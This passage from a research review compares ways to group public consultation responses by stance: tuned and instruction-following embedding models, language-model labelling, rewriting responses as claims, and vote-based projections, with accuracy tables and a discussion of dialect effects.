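1. Collect political and social issues from Kialo and from the data of the Habermas Machine, a project that used AI to help groups find common ground. GPT-4o-mini filters out issues that aren't genuine policy debates, leaving a pool of 2,000.
2. Have Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions on each issue, from strongly supportive to strongly opposed, with an average length of about 25 words.
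3. Sample opinions as anchors and have GPT-4o rewrite each one twice. One version reverses the stance but keeps nearly all the wording, and the other keeps the stance but uses completely different words.

The prompt's example for the third step is the opinion "Renewable energy must be prioritized above all else". In the reversed version, renewable energy is worth considering but should not come above all else. In the agreeing version, dependence on fossil fuels is the greatest threat, and the government must act decisively on clean power. One difficulty with this method is that a rewrite in very different words can also change the opinion a little. Someone could want renewable energy to come first without thinking that dependence on fossil fuels is the greatest threat.

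Blair and colleagues call the training decorrelated preference tuning. It uses the contrastive loss introduced at the start, with LoRA, and needs little data. For sentence-T5-XL, the best settings used 750 triplets and only 46 weight updates, which took less than 20 minutes on one A100 processor. Giving LoRA more capacity to change the model lowered accuracy. With the largest LoRA matrices they tried, accuracy on natural triplets was 63.8%, below the untuned model's 65.2%. Their loss scored 68.7% and a common alternative scored 68.6%, so the choice of loss made almost no difference.

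### What the tuning improves

The table shows accuracy before and after tuning, in per cent. The tuned figures are averages over five training runs.

| Model | Natural triplets, before | Natural triplets, after | Hard triplets, before | Hard triplets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 68.6 | 48.3 | 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 63.0 | 26.7 | 78.7 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2 | 61.1 | 6.3 | 32.8 |
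| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 8.2 | 27.4 |

The gains on hard triplets are large, but BGE-large and all-mpnet-base-v2 still place the reversed opinion closer about 70% of the time. The starting model therefore matters a great deal, and more than the choice between the two training methods, at least on natural triplets. Starting from all-mpnet-base-v2, training on synthetic triplets gives 58.6% and training on Kialo arguments gives 58.5%. Blair and colleagues don't report results for StanceAware-SBERT on hard triplets, where their method might have a clearer advantage.

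The hard triplets used for testing also closely resemble the ones used for training, because GPT-4o wrote both with the same prompt. A model could gain some accuracy by learning how GPT-4o tends to paraphrase or reverse an opinion. The natural triplets are a more independent test, because none of the training texts came from the benchmark's datasets. The best model gained 3.4 points on them. GPT-4o attributed most of that model's remaining errors to surface similarity.

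In the example about religion and politics, tuning lowers the reversed statement's similarity to the anchor from 0.87 to 0.79, and the agreeing statement's only from 0.82 to 0.81. The agreeing statement now correctly ranks higher, by 0.02. In the simple model, the ratio of s to v rises from 0.85 to about 1.05, so k-means would slightly prefer the split by stance if both sides and both styles of wording were equally common. If only a tenth of the texts were opposed, the ratio would need to be about 1.67. One triplet can't establish how a whole collection would behave, but a correct ranking evidently doesn't guarantee that clusters will follow stance.

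The improvement varies between people. Among 442 participants in the test data, the tuned sentence-T5-XL was more accurate than the original for 51.6%, equally accurate for 17.2% and less accurate for 31.2%, with an average gain of 2.0 points per participant. In the Polis conversation from Bowling Green, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 65.1% when every triplet counted equally, but only from 61.1% to 61.8% when every participant counted equally. Most of the larger gain must therefore have come from participants who voted on many statements. The per-participant figure is probably more relevant to a consultation, since each person's response should count once.

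Results also differ by topic. Average accuracy per participant rose by more than six points in the two abortion surveys, but by 0.4 in the chatbot survey. Accuracy across all triplets fell on three datasets: the chatbot survey, the Remesh discussion of the right to assemble and the Polis conversation on universal basic income. The largest fall was 7.3 points, on basic income, but that conversation's test data includes only five participants, and their individual accuracies rose by an average of three points.

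### Is the conflict really necessary?

To test whether the deliberate conflict made the difference, the researchers also trained on ordinary triplets. GPT-4o again rewrote each anchor twice, this time keeping most of the words in the agreeing version and using different ones in the opposing version. For the renewable energy example, the agreeing text says that "we must put renewable energy ahead of every other concern", and the opposing text praises cheap and reliable fossil fuels. The researchers searched the same range of settings and ended up using all 2,000 triplets.

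Training on ordinary examples raised sentence-T5-XL to 67.0% on natural triplets and 59.3% on hard ones, compared with 68.6% and 80.0% after training on conflicting triplets. Conflicting examples clearly matter when opponents use similar words. On natural opinions, however, ordinary examples produced more than half of the gain, and conflicting ones added 1.6 points. Training on political opinions seems to help somewhat whether or not the wording conflicts with the stance.

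Tuning the model also improved clustering modestly on Remesh. The researchers regrouped the participants using the tuned model and the same numbers of clusters as before. Participants approved of comments from their own cluster 6.7 percentage points more often than comments from other clusters, up from 5.6 points in the earlier grouping. The gap grew in 10 of the 12 combinations of topic and number of clusters. The average increase was 1.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.8), but the 12 combinations reuse the same participants, so they aren't independent evidence.

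Even on campus protests, where the tuned model did best, the gap was only 8.5 to 11 points. The researchers don't report how large it would be for an ideal grouping, so it's hard to judge how much room for improvement remains. Still, a 32-point gain on hard triplets raised agreement within clusters by about one point.

### Teaching a model to follow a stance instruction

The tuned sentence-T5-XL takes no instruction, so an analyst can't specify the question. Sparacino and colleagues tuned models that do take one. Each training query consists of an instruction, such as "Find evidence refuting", followed by a claim. The query is paired with an argument on the requested side as the positive and with a hard negative. They trained with ten wordings of the support instruction and ten of the attack instruction, and tested with different wordings.

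They trained on 31,800 triplets about 283 claims, again with LoRA. The loss resembles INSTRUCTOR's, and the negatives for each query include the arguments that belong to other queries in the same batch. Each claim appears only once per batch, so those arguments are reliably off-topic.

Training cut Qwen3-Embedding-8B's stance error from 33.5% to 3.9% on the main evaluation set of 750 claims. On the word-deletion measure, before training, the stance word moved wrong-side arguments only about 0.04 further from the query, in similarity, than right-side ones. After training, the difference was about 0.44, large enough for the word to change the ranking.

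A model like this has to be used carefully in a larger system, because an untuned reranker can undo most of what the training achieved. When the researchers passed the model's results to the untuned reranker from the same family, the share of correct arguments on the smaller set of 71 claims fell from 95.0% to 64.5%, and the stance error rose from 2.0% to 35.3%.

Some of the success may come from how the arguments are worded. Hugging Face displays training examples for one of the tuned models, and several begin with "The claim is true because" or "The claim is false because". A model can learn to match "refuting" with "false" without using the argument that follows. If many of the test arguments open in the same way, the low stance error is poor evidence of how well the model would group consultation responses, which seldom state their stance so explicitly.

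### When the model loses the topic

After training, Qwen3-Embedding-8B also returned more arguments about the wrong claim (13.7%, up from 3.7%). Most of these were on the requested side, such as an argument against some other claim when the instruction asked for attacks. Sparacino and colleagues call this topical collapse and suggest that the hard negatives cause it. Both arguments in each triplet concern the claim in the query, so they differ in stance but not in topic. The off-topic arguments elsewhere in the batch were evidently not enough to prevent this.

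On the main set, the training removed wrong-side arguments from about 30% of the places in the results. Correct arguments filled about two thirds of those places and arguments on other claims filled the rest, so "collapse" is a strong word for what happened there. The results were worse on unfamiliar material. On the AVeriTeC arguments, the share on the wrong claim rose from 14% to 32%. On a small medical collection about brain tumours, the training reduced the share of correct arguments from 66.6% to 63.9%.

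The mixed version, one of two changes tried on the training data, keeps the number of triplets at 31,800 but divides the negatives equally into three kinds: arguments on the same claim but the wrong side, on another claim but the requested side, and on another claim and the wrong side. The model then has to attend to the topic as well as the stance.

The other change makes the hard negatives harder. Natural arguments for and against a claim had little wording in common. Their average overlap, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both texts, was only 0.09, so a model could tell the two sides apart by incidental differences in vocabulary. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash write inverted versions of arguments, which raised the overlap to 0.59, then replaced half of the natural hard negatives with these versions.

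Simply negating an argument could create a false statement, and a model might learn to recognise falsehood instead of stance. The inverted versions therefore accept the argument's facts but deny that they support its claim. For instance, "Evictions fell after the city capped rents, so the cap protects tenants" could become "Evictions fell after the city capped rents, but a new legal aid scheme was responsible, so the cap doesn't protect tenants."

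The table gives the results on the 750 claims, in per cent.

| Model | Training | Correct | Stance error | Wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | None | 62.8 | 33.5 | 3.7 |
| | Hard negatives only | 82.4 | 3.9 | 13.7 |
| | Mixed negatives | 83.5 | 4.9 | 11.6 |
| | Mixed, with inverted arguments | 84.5 | 6.2 | 9.4 |
| INSTRUCTOR-XL | None | 54.3 | 41.1 | 4.7 |
| | Hard negatives only | 70.2 | 17.5 | 12.3 |
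| | Mixed negatives | 65.1 | 28.2 | 6.7 |
| | Mixed, with inverted arguments | 63.0 | 31.4 | 5.6 |
| BGE-Large | None | 49.7 | 35.9 | 14.5 |
| | Hard negatives only | 62.7 | 12.4 | 25.0 |
| | Mixed negatives | 67.7 | 17.3 | 15.1 |
| | Mixed, with inverted arguments | 65.7 | 23.2 | 11.2 |

For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the changes repair part of the damage and raise stance error only slightly. Stance error rises much more for the two smaller models. INSTRUCTOR-XL loses over half of its improvement in stance error and does best overall with hard negatives alone. BGE-Large gets more arguments right with the mixed training, but its stance error nearly doubles once the inverted arguments are included.

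Sparacino and colleagues suspect that the smaller models lack the capacity to represent topic and stance together. The models may instead have been trained on too few hard negatives. The mixed training kept the total number of triplets the same, so it contained only a third as many hard negatives. Adding off-topic examples without removing any hard negatives would help distinguish the two explanations.

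Adding a keyword search to the ranking is an easier way to keep the results on topic. With a 10% weight on keywords, the best Qwen3-Embedding-8B model improved from 69.0% to 72.3% correct on the medical collection. But keyword matching doesn't account for stance, and on the 750 claims it raised the stance error from 6.2% to 8.3% with no gain in correct arguments.

### When every text answers the same question

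Topical collapse matters less in a consultation with one question, because there are no responses about other claims to confuse with the relevant ones. Excluding results on the wrong claim, the stance error of Qwen3-Embedding-8B is about 4.5% after training on hard negatives alone and 6.8% after the mixed training with inverted arguments. The model trained on hard negatives alone would then be the slightly better choice, despite its worse topical collapse.

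That reasoning assumes that everything in a response concerns the question. A supporter of rent control might spend most of an answer attacking a landlords' association, and a model that responds mainly to words of opposition could group this answer with those of rent control's opponents. Stance depends on its target, so a model that discards information about the topic may also discard information about what the writer opposes. Long responses that cover several proposals have the same problem, which an analyst could reduce by embedding the passages on each proposal separately.

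Embeddings that capture topic less well would also be less useful for mapping the reasons behind a position. One opponent of rent control may object because of housing supply and another because of property rights, and those reasons differ in topic.

It isn't clear whether preference tuning causes topical collapse. Its triplets also pair texts on a single issue, but it makes only 46 small updates, compared with nearly 4,000 in a run by Sparacino and colleagues. The vote benchmark couldn't detect this, because both statements in a triplet always come from the same conversation or survey.

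### Models available for download

All three research groups have released trained models, and the table lists one from each. Sparacino and colleagues also link to a wider collection of their models and datasets.

| Checkpoint | Starting model | Training examples | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| StanceAware-SBERT | all-mpnet-base-v2 | Arguments for and against claims on Kialo | None |
| embeddings-for-preferences-st5-xl | sentence-T5-XL | Synthetic triplets in which wording and stance conflict | None |
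| bge-large-stance-mixed | BGE-large-en-v1.5 | Arguments for and against claims, with mixed negatives | On the query only |

StanceAware-SBERT is a small set of LoRA weights that the user adds to the base model. Of the three models, embeddings-for-preferences-st5-xl has the best direct evidence for clustering responses to a single question, because it is the only one whose training method researchers have tested by grouping participants. The analyst can embed the responses without labels or a prompt.

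The instruction-following checkpoint was trained by comparing queries with plain arguments, never arguments with each other, so there is no particular reason to expect good clusters from k-means. An analyst could instead embed two queries, one asking for arguments in favour of rent control and one for arguments against it, and assign each response to the closer query. Ghafouri and colleagues propose something similar for tweets, using the statements "abortion is murder" and "abortion is healthcare" as the two reference points. The procedure works like Tsirtsis and colleagues' classifier, but uses two written queries instead of averages from hundreds of labelled texts. The analyst would still need to check the results on a labelled sample, because Sparacino and colleagues tested only how the model ranks arguments for one query at a time, and a response could be closer to one query for reasons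 unrelated to its stance.

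## The case for using language-model judgements or votes instead

Prompting and retraining both rely on the embedding to separate the two sides. The third view is that stance should not be decided from one vector per text. A response may support rent control, oppose an exemption for new buildings and complain about the consultation itself, yet a single vector has to represent all of this, along with the response's topic, tone and length. The difference between for and against can be one word, such as "don't", which may barely change the vector.

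Proponents of this approach would determine stance from language-model judgements or votes and use embeddings, if at all, for other tasks, such as grouping the reasons on each side. A language model can label the stance of each response or rewrite the response as a plain claim before embedding. A program can also learn from participants' votes which directions in the embedding matter for stance, although this is a compromise because it still infers stance from the embedding.

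### Labelling each response with a language model

*When Models Disagree* reports a test of labelling on 1,260 public comments about a proposed US rule on which foods shops must stock to accept SNAP benefits, a form of federal food assistance. The researchers gave four language models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium) the text of the rule and the comments, and asked whether each comment supported or opposed the rule.

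On 150 comments that the researchers had labelled, the models' average accuracy ranged from 92.7% for GPT-5.4 to 95.6% for Mistral. Each model received five differently worded prompts, and the wording changed its accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. Embedding models can be much more sensitive to wording, as with the 16-point gap between two prompts for classifying tweets by sentiment, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

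The four models disagreed about the stance of 80 comments, or 6.3%. In a consultation with 50,000 responses, the same rate would leave 3,150 for people to read, a manageable number. The researchers want agencies to use several models in roughly this way, keeping every model's answer and sending the disagreements to human reviewers. The rate may somewhat understate disagreement on more varied comments, though, because 475 of the comments were near-copies of nine campaign letters. If none of the disputed comments were form letters, the models disagreed on about 10% of the rest.

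Agreement between models doesn't guarantee a correct label either. The four models had an average error rate of 6.0%. They disagreed on 6.3% of comments, and at most three of them can be wrong when they disagree on a two-way choice, so those comments account for at most 4.7 points of the average. The remainder suggests that all four models contradicted the human label on at least 1% of comments. This is a rough estimate, because the accuracy figures come from only 150 comments and the human labels may contain mistakes.

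The researchers also tried a more structured prompt, with 17 arguments that experts had identified in an earlier study of the same comments. Stance accuracy was slightly lower, at 91 to 93%, and disagreement about stance rose to 8.7%. This may be because a model had to find the best-matching argument and then copy the stance attached to it. A supporter who spends most of a comment worrying about costs to small shops could therefore be labelled an opponent. The structured prompt also allowed the answer "Unknown", which gave the models another way to differ.

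Labelling stance was much easier than labelling reasons. With the open prompts, all four models agreed on the main argument for only 1.4% of comments, even after the researchers merged differently worded versions of the same argument. With the list of 17 arguments, the models matched the human label in 41 to 70% of cases. An analyst can therefore trust a language model's count of supporters more than its explanation of why they support the rule.

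### When a small error rate matters

A model with 94% accuracy can still misrepresent a minority. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 respondents oppose a policy and the model labels 94% of each side correctly. It will label 4,700 opponents correctly but also label 2,700 supporters as opponents. The reported opposition is then 14.8% instead of 10%, and more than a third of the people counted as opponents are supporters.

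If the analyst knows the error rate e from a labelled sample, and it is the same on both sides, the true share is

true share = (reported share − e) / (1 − 2e)

In the example, this is (0.148 − 0.06) / 0.88 = 0.10. This calculation corrects the total but can't identify which of the 7,400 responses are mislabelled.

Error rates often differ between sides, as Kleiman and colleagues found when they tested the stance labels in their classroom tool. The tool's developers had given up on embeddings because opposite statements received similar vectors. In the test, a language model extracted the main claim from each of 200 answers to the statement that all objects change shape when they collide. A program then sorted the extracted claims by their wording into "all objects", "only some or none" and "unsure". The results matched one human coder's labels 85% of the time.

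Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.69. It is defined as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement. Accuracy was 94% for students who thought only some or no objects change shape, but 74% for those who thought all of them do. Most errors involved cautious answers such as "I think all objects probably change", which the tool assigned to the other side. The sorting program may be partly to blame, since it relied on particular words.

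This is weak evidence about real classrooms, because the researchers wrote the answers and only one person labelled their stances. But the same type of error could affect consultations. If one side tends to hedge more than the other, a model that treats caution as disagreement will undercount that side.

A language model can also help when the analyst doesn't know the positions in advance. In normal use, the tool has GPT-5.1 read a whole class's answers, identify two to four positions and assign each student to one. For a class of 30, assessing the answers and forming the groups takes less than two minutes. Thousands of long responses wouldn't fit as easily into one request, so an analyst would probably have to find the positions in a sample and label the rest separately.

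### Rewriting responses before embedding them

A language model can also prepare the texts and leave the grouping to an embedding model. Pang-Naylor and colleagues, for instance, used one to rewrite texts so that they kept only the aspect of interest or lost their subject matter. Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026) developed a fuller version of this approach in *The GDN-CC Dataset* for the Grand Débat National, a consultation France held in 2019. They used answers to its open questions on tax, the environment, public services and democracy.

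Their method, corpus clarification, has three steps:

1. Divide a contribution into argumentative units, each about one topic. The parts of a unit need not be next to each other in the text.
2. Mark the parts of each unit as statements (feelings or observations), solutions (proposals) or premises (reasons and examples).
3. Rewrite the unit as a clear claim that makes sense by itself, in a standard style.

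The first step avoids using one vector for several positions. An answer about both rent control and planning law becomes two texts, and each can go into its own group. The analyst still has to track who wrote each unit, because some contributions contained as many as eleven, and counting units instead of people would give those writers more weight.

The third step rewrites everyone's text in the same style. Lequeu and colleagues want to treat all citizens alike, citing research that links clear writing to socioeconomic status. In the simple model with stance on one axis and wording on the other, this rewriting reduces v.

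Five annotators trained in political science divided 1,231 contributions into 2,285 units and corrected the rewritten claims that four language models had drafted. The researchers then used this material to train small models that can run on a public body's own computers. They ran these models on about 240,000 contributions, which produced about 300,000 units.

To see whether this helped clustering, they embedded the texts with a small generic model, reduced the embeddings' dimensions and clustered them. They compared clusters of the original contributions, the extracted units and the rewritten claims. For each comparison of two versions, they drew 400 cases. In each case, GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, saw two texts from a cluster in one version and two from a cluster in the other, and chose the more coherent pair.

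| Comparison | Preferred | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original contributions or extracted units | Extracted units | 84% |
| Extracted units or rewritten claims | Rewritten claims | 91% |
| Extracted units, clustered directly or by their rewritten versions | Clusters based on rewritten versions | 90% |

The last comparison is the most informative because both pairs consist of unrewritten units and differ only in how the units were grouped. The clusters based on the rewritten versions won 361 of the 400 cases, lost 26 and tied 13. A preference for tidier sentences might explain the judge's choices in the second comparison, but it can't explain this result.

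But the judge assessed thematic consistency, not stance. Its instructions favoured pairs that were specific and addressed the same subject "using the same approach". The examples contrasted mixed topics with matching ones, such as two calls to raise the minimum wage, and none showed opposed positions on one topic. A demand for higher fuel tax paired with a demand for lower fuel tax might have scored quite well. A clustering with smaller groups would also have an advantage, because two texts from a small group tend to be more alike. The researchers themselves caution that language-model judges are sensitive to their prompts.

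They also report that the average silhouette score rose from 0.46 for the units to 0.59 for the rewritten claims. For a text whose average distance is a to its own cluster and b to the nearest other cluster, the score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart. Giving every text the same style could plausibly produce such a value, but a high value doesn't show that the clusters group texts by opinion.

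Rewriting could even make grouping by stance worse, because a generic model gets some help from the different words supporters and opponents use, and a standard style may remove those differences. Two angry, very different answers could become "Rents must be capped" and "Rents must not be capped". These have the same form as the statements about objects changing shape that embeddings handled badly in the classroom tool. An analyst could have the rewriting model state the position explicitly, for instance by starting each claim with a phrase like "This person opposes the cap", but then the language model has already labelled the stance.

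### What rewriting adds and removes

Lequeu and colleagues also studied errors in the drafts. Near the end of the project, the annotators had to correct the first draft they received instead of requesting another, and they changed 26.7% of these drafts. Of the 100 corrections the researchers examined, 72 removed analysis or conclusions that the citizen hadn't expressed, even though the models were instructed in the prompt not to add anything.

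One citizen wrote, "Tax owners of large-engine vehicles." The language model added that this would encourage people to choose less polluting vehicles. The stance on the tax is unchanged, but the writer now appears to have an environmental motive, when the real one might be fairness or revenue. If an analyst later clusters the reasons for supporting the tax, this response will probably end up among the environmental ones.

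Training on the corrected examples largely fixed this. In a manual check of 100 rewritten claims from the tuned Gemma 2 9B, only 2% contained added analysis, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1. The most common remaining problem was oversimplification, which affected 12%. Lequeu and colleagues consider oversimplification less serious than inventing a reason, but losing a qualification can matter for stance, as when "Cap rents, but only for five years" becomes "Cap rents".

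They also acknowledge that a standard style can remove feeling, nuance and a person's own voice, and recommend that analysts keep the original text in mind. Showing each rewritten claim next to its source would at least let readers see what changed.

### Learning a projection from votes

Blair and colleagues also use the votes in their benchmark to find the parts of an existing embedding that predict agreement. The embedding model stays frozen, meaning that its weights don't change. A matrix L converts each vector into a shorter one, called a projection, and the predicted appeal of a statement x to a person who wrote a is

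U(a, x) = −|La − Lx|²

This is an ideal-point model. Political scientists have long used such models to place legislators according to their votes, on the assumption that people prefer whatever lies closest to their own position. Here La is the participant's position, and U is highest, at zero, for a statement in exactly the same place. The predicted probability that the participant prefers statement p to statement n is

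1 / (1 + e^−(U(a, p) − U(a, n)))

Training adjusts L to make the preferences in the actual votes more probable, separately for each topic.

The rank of L is the number of independent directions it keeps. A rank-1 L maps every text to a point on a line, perhaps running from opposition to support, and a rank-2 L maps it to a point on a plane. In the simple model with stance and wording, L = (1 0) has rank 1 and maps the four texts to s, s, −s and −s. This removes the difference in wording, so k-means separates the two sides however small s is.

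The rank-20 projection of sentence-T5-XL ranked 77.6% of natural triplets correctly, compared with 65.2% for the original embedding and 68.6% after preference tuning. On hard triplets, the projection scored 81.1% without training on any, slightly above the tuned model's 80.0%. For the anchor about religion and politics, the reversed statement's similarity to the anchor fell from 0.87 to −0.74, and the agreeing paraphrase's rose from 0.82 to 0.99.

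Even at rank 1, accuracy was 70.1% on natural triplets and 74.0% on hard ones, so a single direction per topic predicts votes a little better than a model tuned on opinions in general. Accuracy improved up to rank 20 and then levelled off, which suggests that people's votes reflect more than a single for-or-against direction but far fewer directions than the embedding contains.

The method needs little data. On average, about 50 labelled triplets were enough to match the tuned model on natural triplets, and adding data beyond 1,000 triplets brought little further benefit. Each triplet is a comparison rather than a single vote, so someone who approves five statements and rejects ten supplies 50 triplets. But one person's votes would poorly predict everyone else's, so the analyst should draw the comparisons from many participants.

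### Is stance already in the vector?

A linear projection can only combine numbers that are already in the embedding, so its success supports the premise behind stance prompts, at least for information about which statements a person will endorse. When Blair and colleagues replaced the projection with a small neural network, which is more flexible, accuracy fell to 73.5% on natural triplets and 66.5% on hard ones, probably because the network fitted accidental patterns in the votes.

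But the result doesn't show that an embedding model can find the same directions from a prompt. The program used the votes to choose which directions to keep, whereas the model would have to choose them from a description. Some of the information may also not be about stance, since people also vote on how well a statement makes its point.

A projection learned from votes can even come to rely on wording, because directions that represent vocabulary can help to predict ordinary votes. Blair and colleagues suspect that their projection keeps some of these directions. As evidence, they learned a second projection from the tuned model, in which wording already had less influence. Accuracy on hard triplets rose from 81.1% to 87.4%, while accuracy on natural triplets hardly changed, at 78.0%. An analyst who has votes may therefore get the best results by combining them with a tuned model.

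The evidence that the projection produces better groups is weaker. When the researchers repeated the Remesh clustering with the projection, the gap in approval between people's own clusters and other clusters was 6.6 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for the original embedding. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −1.3 to 3.1 points, so it could be zero. On foreign intervention, the gap was 11.4 points with five clusters but only 0.7 with eight, so ranking statements correctly for each person evidently doesn't ensure stable groups.

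### Comparing the costs and risks

The table compares these methods with a stance prompt for a consultation on a stated question.

| Method | Work for a new question | Labels needed | What a reader can check | Main new source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance prompt | Embed every response again | None to run, some to choose a prompt | Which texts are in each group | The wording of the prompt |
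| Language-model labels | Judge every response again | None to run, some to measure errors | A label for each text, with a quotation if requested | Misread hedging or mixed views |
| Rewriting | Little, after rewriting the collection once | None for a general model, about 1,200 annotated contributions for the tuned French ones | The original beside the rewritten claim | Added reasons and lost qualifications |
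| Projection from votes | Collect votes and fit a small matrix | At least about 50 comparisons per topic | The votes, but not what each direction means | Who votes and which statements they see |

Cost is unlikely to decide the choice for a single question. With the British government's Consult tool, expert checking probably cost more than the £240 spent on sorting. Labelling may become expensive with dozens of questions or very long submissions. Kleiman and colleagues note that commercial models also raise concerns about delay and privacy. Running an open model on the analyst's own computers avoids some of these concerns.

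Labels are the easiest output to challenge. A citizen can read "opposes rent control" beside their own answer and object, whereas a position in a space of hundreds of dimensions gives them little to dispute. But the label doesn't show how the model reached it. Lequeu and colleagues object to using language models for end-to-end political analysis because the process is opaque, the models carry social and cultural biases, and public bodies would come to depend on private companies. They prefer to have a model clean up the text and leave the grouping to simpler methods that people can inspect. However, a model that rewrites the text is already interpreting the citizen's words before the inspectable step begins.

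Votes remove the need for a machine to interpret stance, at least for the people and statements they cover. But an ordinary written consultation doesn't collect them, and people who take the time to vote may differ from those who only write. To work without votes, Blair and colleagues propose generating hard triplets about the specific topic and tuning the model on those. An analyst could also have a language model label a few hundred responses and learn a projection from its labels. Neither option is as independent as real votes, because any bias in the language model would pass into the projection.

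### The reply from defenders of embeddings

Defenders of embeddings can point out that a label is useful for only one question. A stored set of vectors also lets an analyst find duplicates, search for similar responses and map the reasons behind a position without another call to a language model. Comparing two vectors takes a few hundred multiplications, far less computation than processing both texts with a language model.

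This argument is weaker for instruction-conditioned embeddings because the analyst must recompute them for each question. A projection keeps most of the benefit because the analyst stores the original vectors once and multiplies them by a small matrix for each topic.

Distances can also show how much two opinions differ. A label of "support" covers both a person who would accept a modest rent cap and one who wants to abolish private landlords, so two labels are too coarse for the uses Blair and colleagues have in mind. They want distances between opinions so that organisers can form discussion groups with a chosen amount of disagreement, or select a few statements that represent a large group fairly.

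They used three surveys, in which people rated statements from 0 to 6, to test whether the distances reflect degrees of agreement. The table shows the rank correlation between these ratings and the similarity of each statement to the person's own writing.

| Survey | Original embedding | Tuned embedding | Projection from votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, first group | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Abortion, second group | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
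| Personalised chatbots | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The original distances correlate only moderately with how much people agree, and tuning or votes improve the correlation. On abortion, the projection's distances are useful for comparing degrees of agreement. On chatbots, even the better of the two methods leaves most of the variation unexplained.

A language model could also rate each response on a scale from strong opposition to strong support, which would recover some of the gradation without an embedding. But two equally strong supporters with incompatible reasons would get the same rating. An analyst who needs to count each side and understand its reasons could take the stance from the labels and use the embedding separately within each side, as the Reddit study of data centres did with its explanations.

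## Does grouping by stance hold across dialects and registers?

No published study appears to test directly whether grouping by stance holds across dialects and registers. It matters in practice because responses to a consultation on rent control, for example, might come from both a landlords' solicitor and a tenant typing on a phone, and a useful method has to group them by their position on rent control, however they write. Researchers could test this by embedding texts that argue each side in at least two dialects or registers, then comparing the groups that form with and without a stance instruction.

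The closest studies each cover only part of the question. Tsirtsis and colleagues built a classifier from stance-prompted embeddings that transferred from web sentences to tweets on abortion, so the direction that separates supporters from opponents must be similar in the two formats. But they did not vary dialect, and they never pooled the formats, so k-means might still split a mixed collection by format rather than by stance.

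*Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) compares stance detection across dialects, but it tests language models that label tweets directly, without embeddings. It uses a classifier to mark each tweet as African American or standard American English. One tweet marked as African American English contains "guess wat" and "u", spellings that are as much a texting habit as a feature of a dialect, so a difference between the two sets of tweets could be a difference in register. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, has plenty of dialect data, but its dialect clustering tasks score models on how well they group texts by dialect, which an analyst of stance would count as a failure.

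Stance may also correlate with dialect or register in real collections. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) quotes the sociolinguist Kiesling, who argued that social groups differ mainly in the stances they habitually take and that personal style reflects the same habits. Linguists use "stance" broadly, to include emotion and certainty, so his claim doesn't predict who will support a rent cap, but it does suggest that an analyst shouldn't assume each dialect contains the same mix of opinions.

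### How far a dialect moves a text

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of the same text in different dialects, using EmbeddingGemma, a model with 300 million parameters. For one set of texts, a program applied grammatical rules to turn standard American English into five other varieties, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. All five scored above 0.98 in similarity with the original. The other set paired real tweets in African American English with versions that people had rewritten in standard English. The table gives average similarities for the tweets.

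| Text compared with the standard English version | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same text with some letters swapped | 0.956 |
| The same text with some letters inserted | 0.951 |
| The original tweet in African American English | 0.92 |
| The same text with some letters deleted | 0.840 |
| The same text with altered capital letters | 0.702 to 0.786 |
| A translation into one of six languages | 0.534 to 0.872 |
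| An unrelated text | 0.41 |

The model clearly gives the two versions of a tweet similar embeddings, but real dialect changed a text's embedding more than random letter swaps did. The generated dialects also look too easy as a test. For vectors of length 1, a similarity of 0.98 means a squared distance of 0.04, compared with 0.16 for a similarity of 0.92. The real and generated sets contain different kinds of text, but a test that used only generated dialect could badly understate the problem.

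A score of 0.92 does not establish that a model groups texts by stance across dialects. Everyone in a consultation answers the same question, so the relevant comparison is with opposing answers in the same dialect, whose similarity will usually be far higher than 0.41. For example, if "Rent caps ain't helping nobody" has a similarity of 0.92 with its standard version, "Rent caps aren't helping anybody", the model matches them by stance only if the dialect version scores lower than 0.92 with the opposing "Rent caps ain't hurting nobody". Yang did not test opposing pairs. Generic models usually failed the hard triplets, but those compared a reversed opinion with a complete paraphrase. A change of dialect alters fewer words, so a model that fails on paraphrases could still match texts correctly across dialects.

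The average also hides whether the dialect moves every text in the same direction. Let x_i be the vector of a standard text, y_i the vector of its dialect version, and m_x and m_y the centres of the two sets. Then

average |x_i − y_i|² = |m_x − m_y|² + average |(x_i − y_i) − (m_x − m_y)|²

With an average similarity of 0.92, the left side is 0.16. If every text moves in the same direction by the same amount, the whole 0.16 goes into the first term and the two centres are 0.4 apart. K-means could easily pick up a difference that large. If each text moves in its own direction, the centres may coincide and dialect only adds noise. In the four-point model from the first section, a uniform shift corresponds to v = 0.2, so s would have to exceed 0.2 for the groups to follow stance.

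Some of the shift is probably consistent. Yang also trained linear classifiers on the internal states of nine language models just before they answered reasoning problems. The classifiers distinguished African American English from standard English with at least 99% accuracy, which would be hard unless the two differed along some common direction. Accuracy stayed above 86% when the models had to read the text one character at a time. These were language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, not embedding models, though developers have built embedding models on Gemma and Qwen. Classifier accuracy also doesn't measure how large the difference is, because a classifier can find information that has little effect on distance, as with the countries in the news articles.

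Matched pairs also leave out differences that arise when people write their answers independently. Respondents who speak different dialects may choose different arguments, examples and lengths, all of which could add to the distance between the groups.

### When a small distance changes the ranking

Older work on informal writing shows that average distances can be misleading. In *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2024) trained two models to imitate the embedding model LASER while also handling typos, slang and abbreviations. Given a standard sentence and a messy version of it, each new model had to place both where LASER placed the standard one. RoLASER reads pieces of words, and c-RoLASER reads characters.

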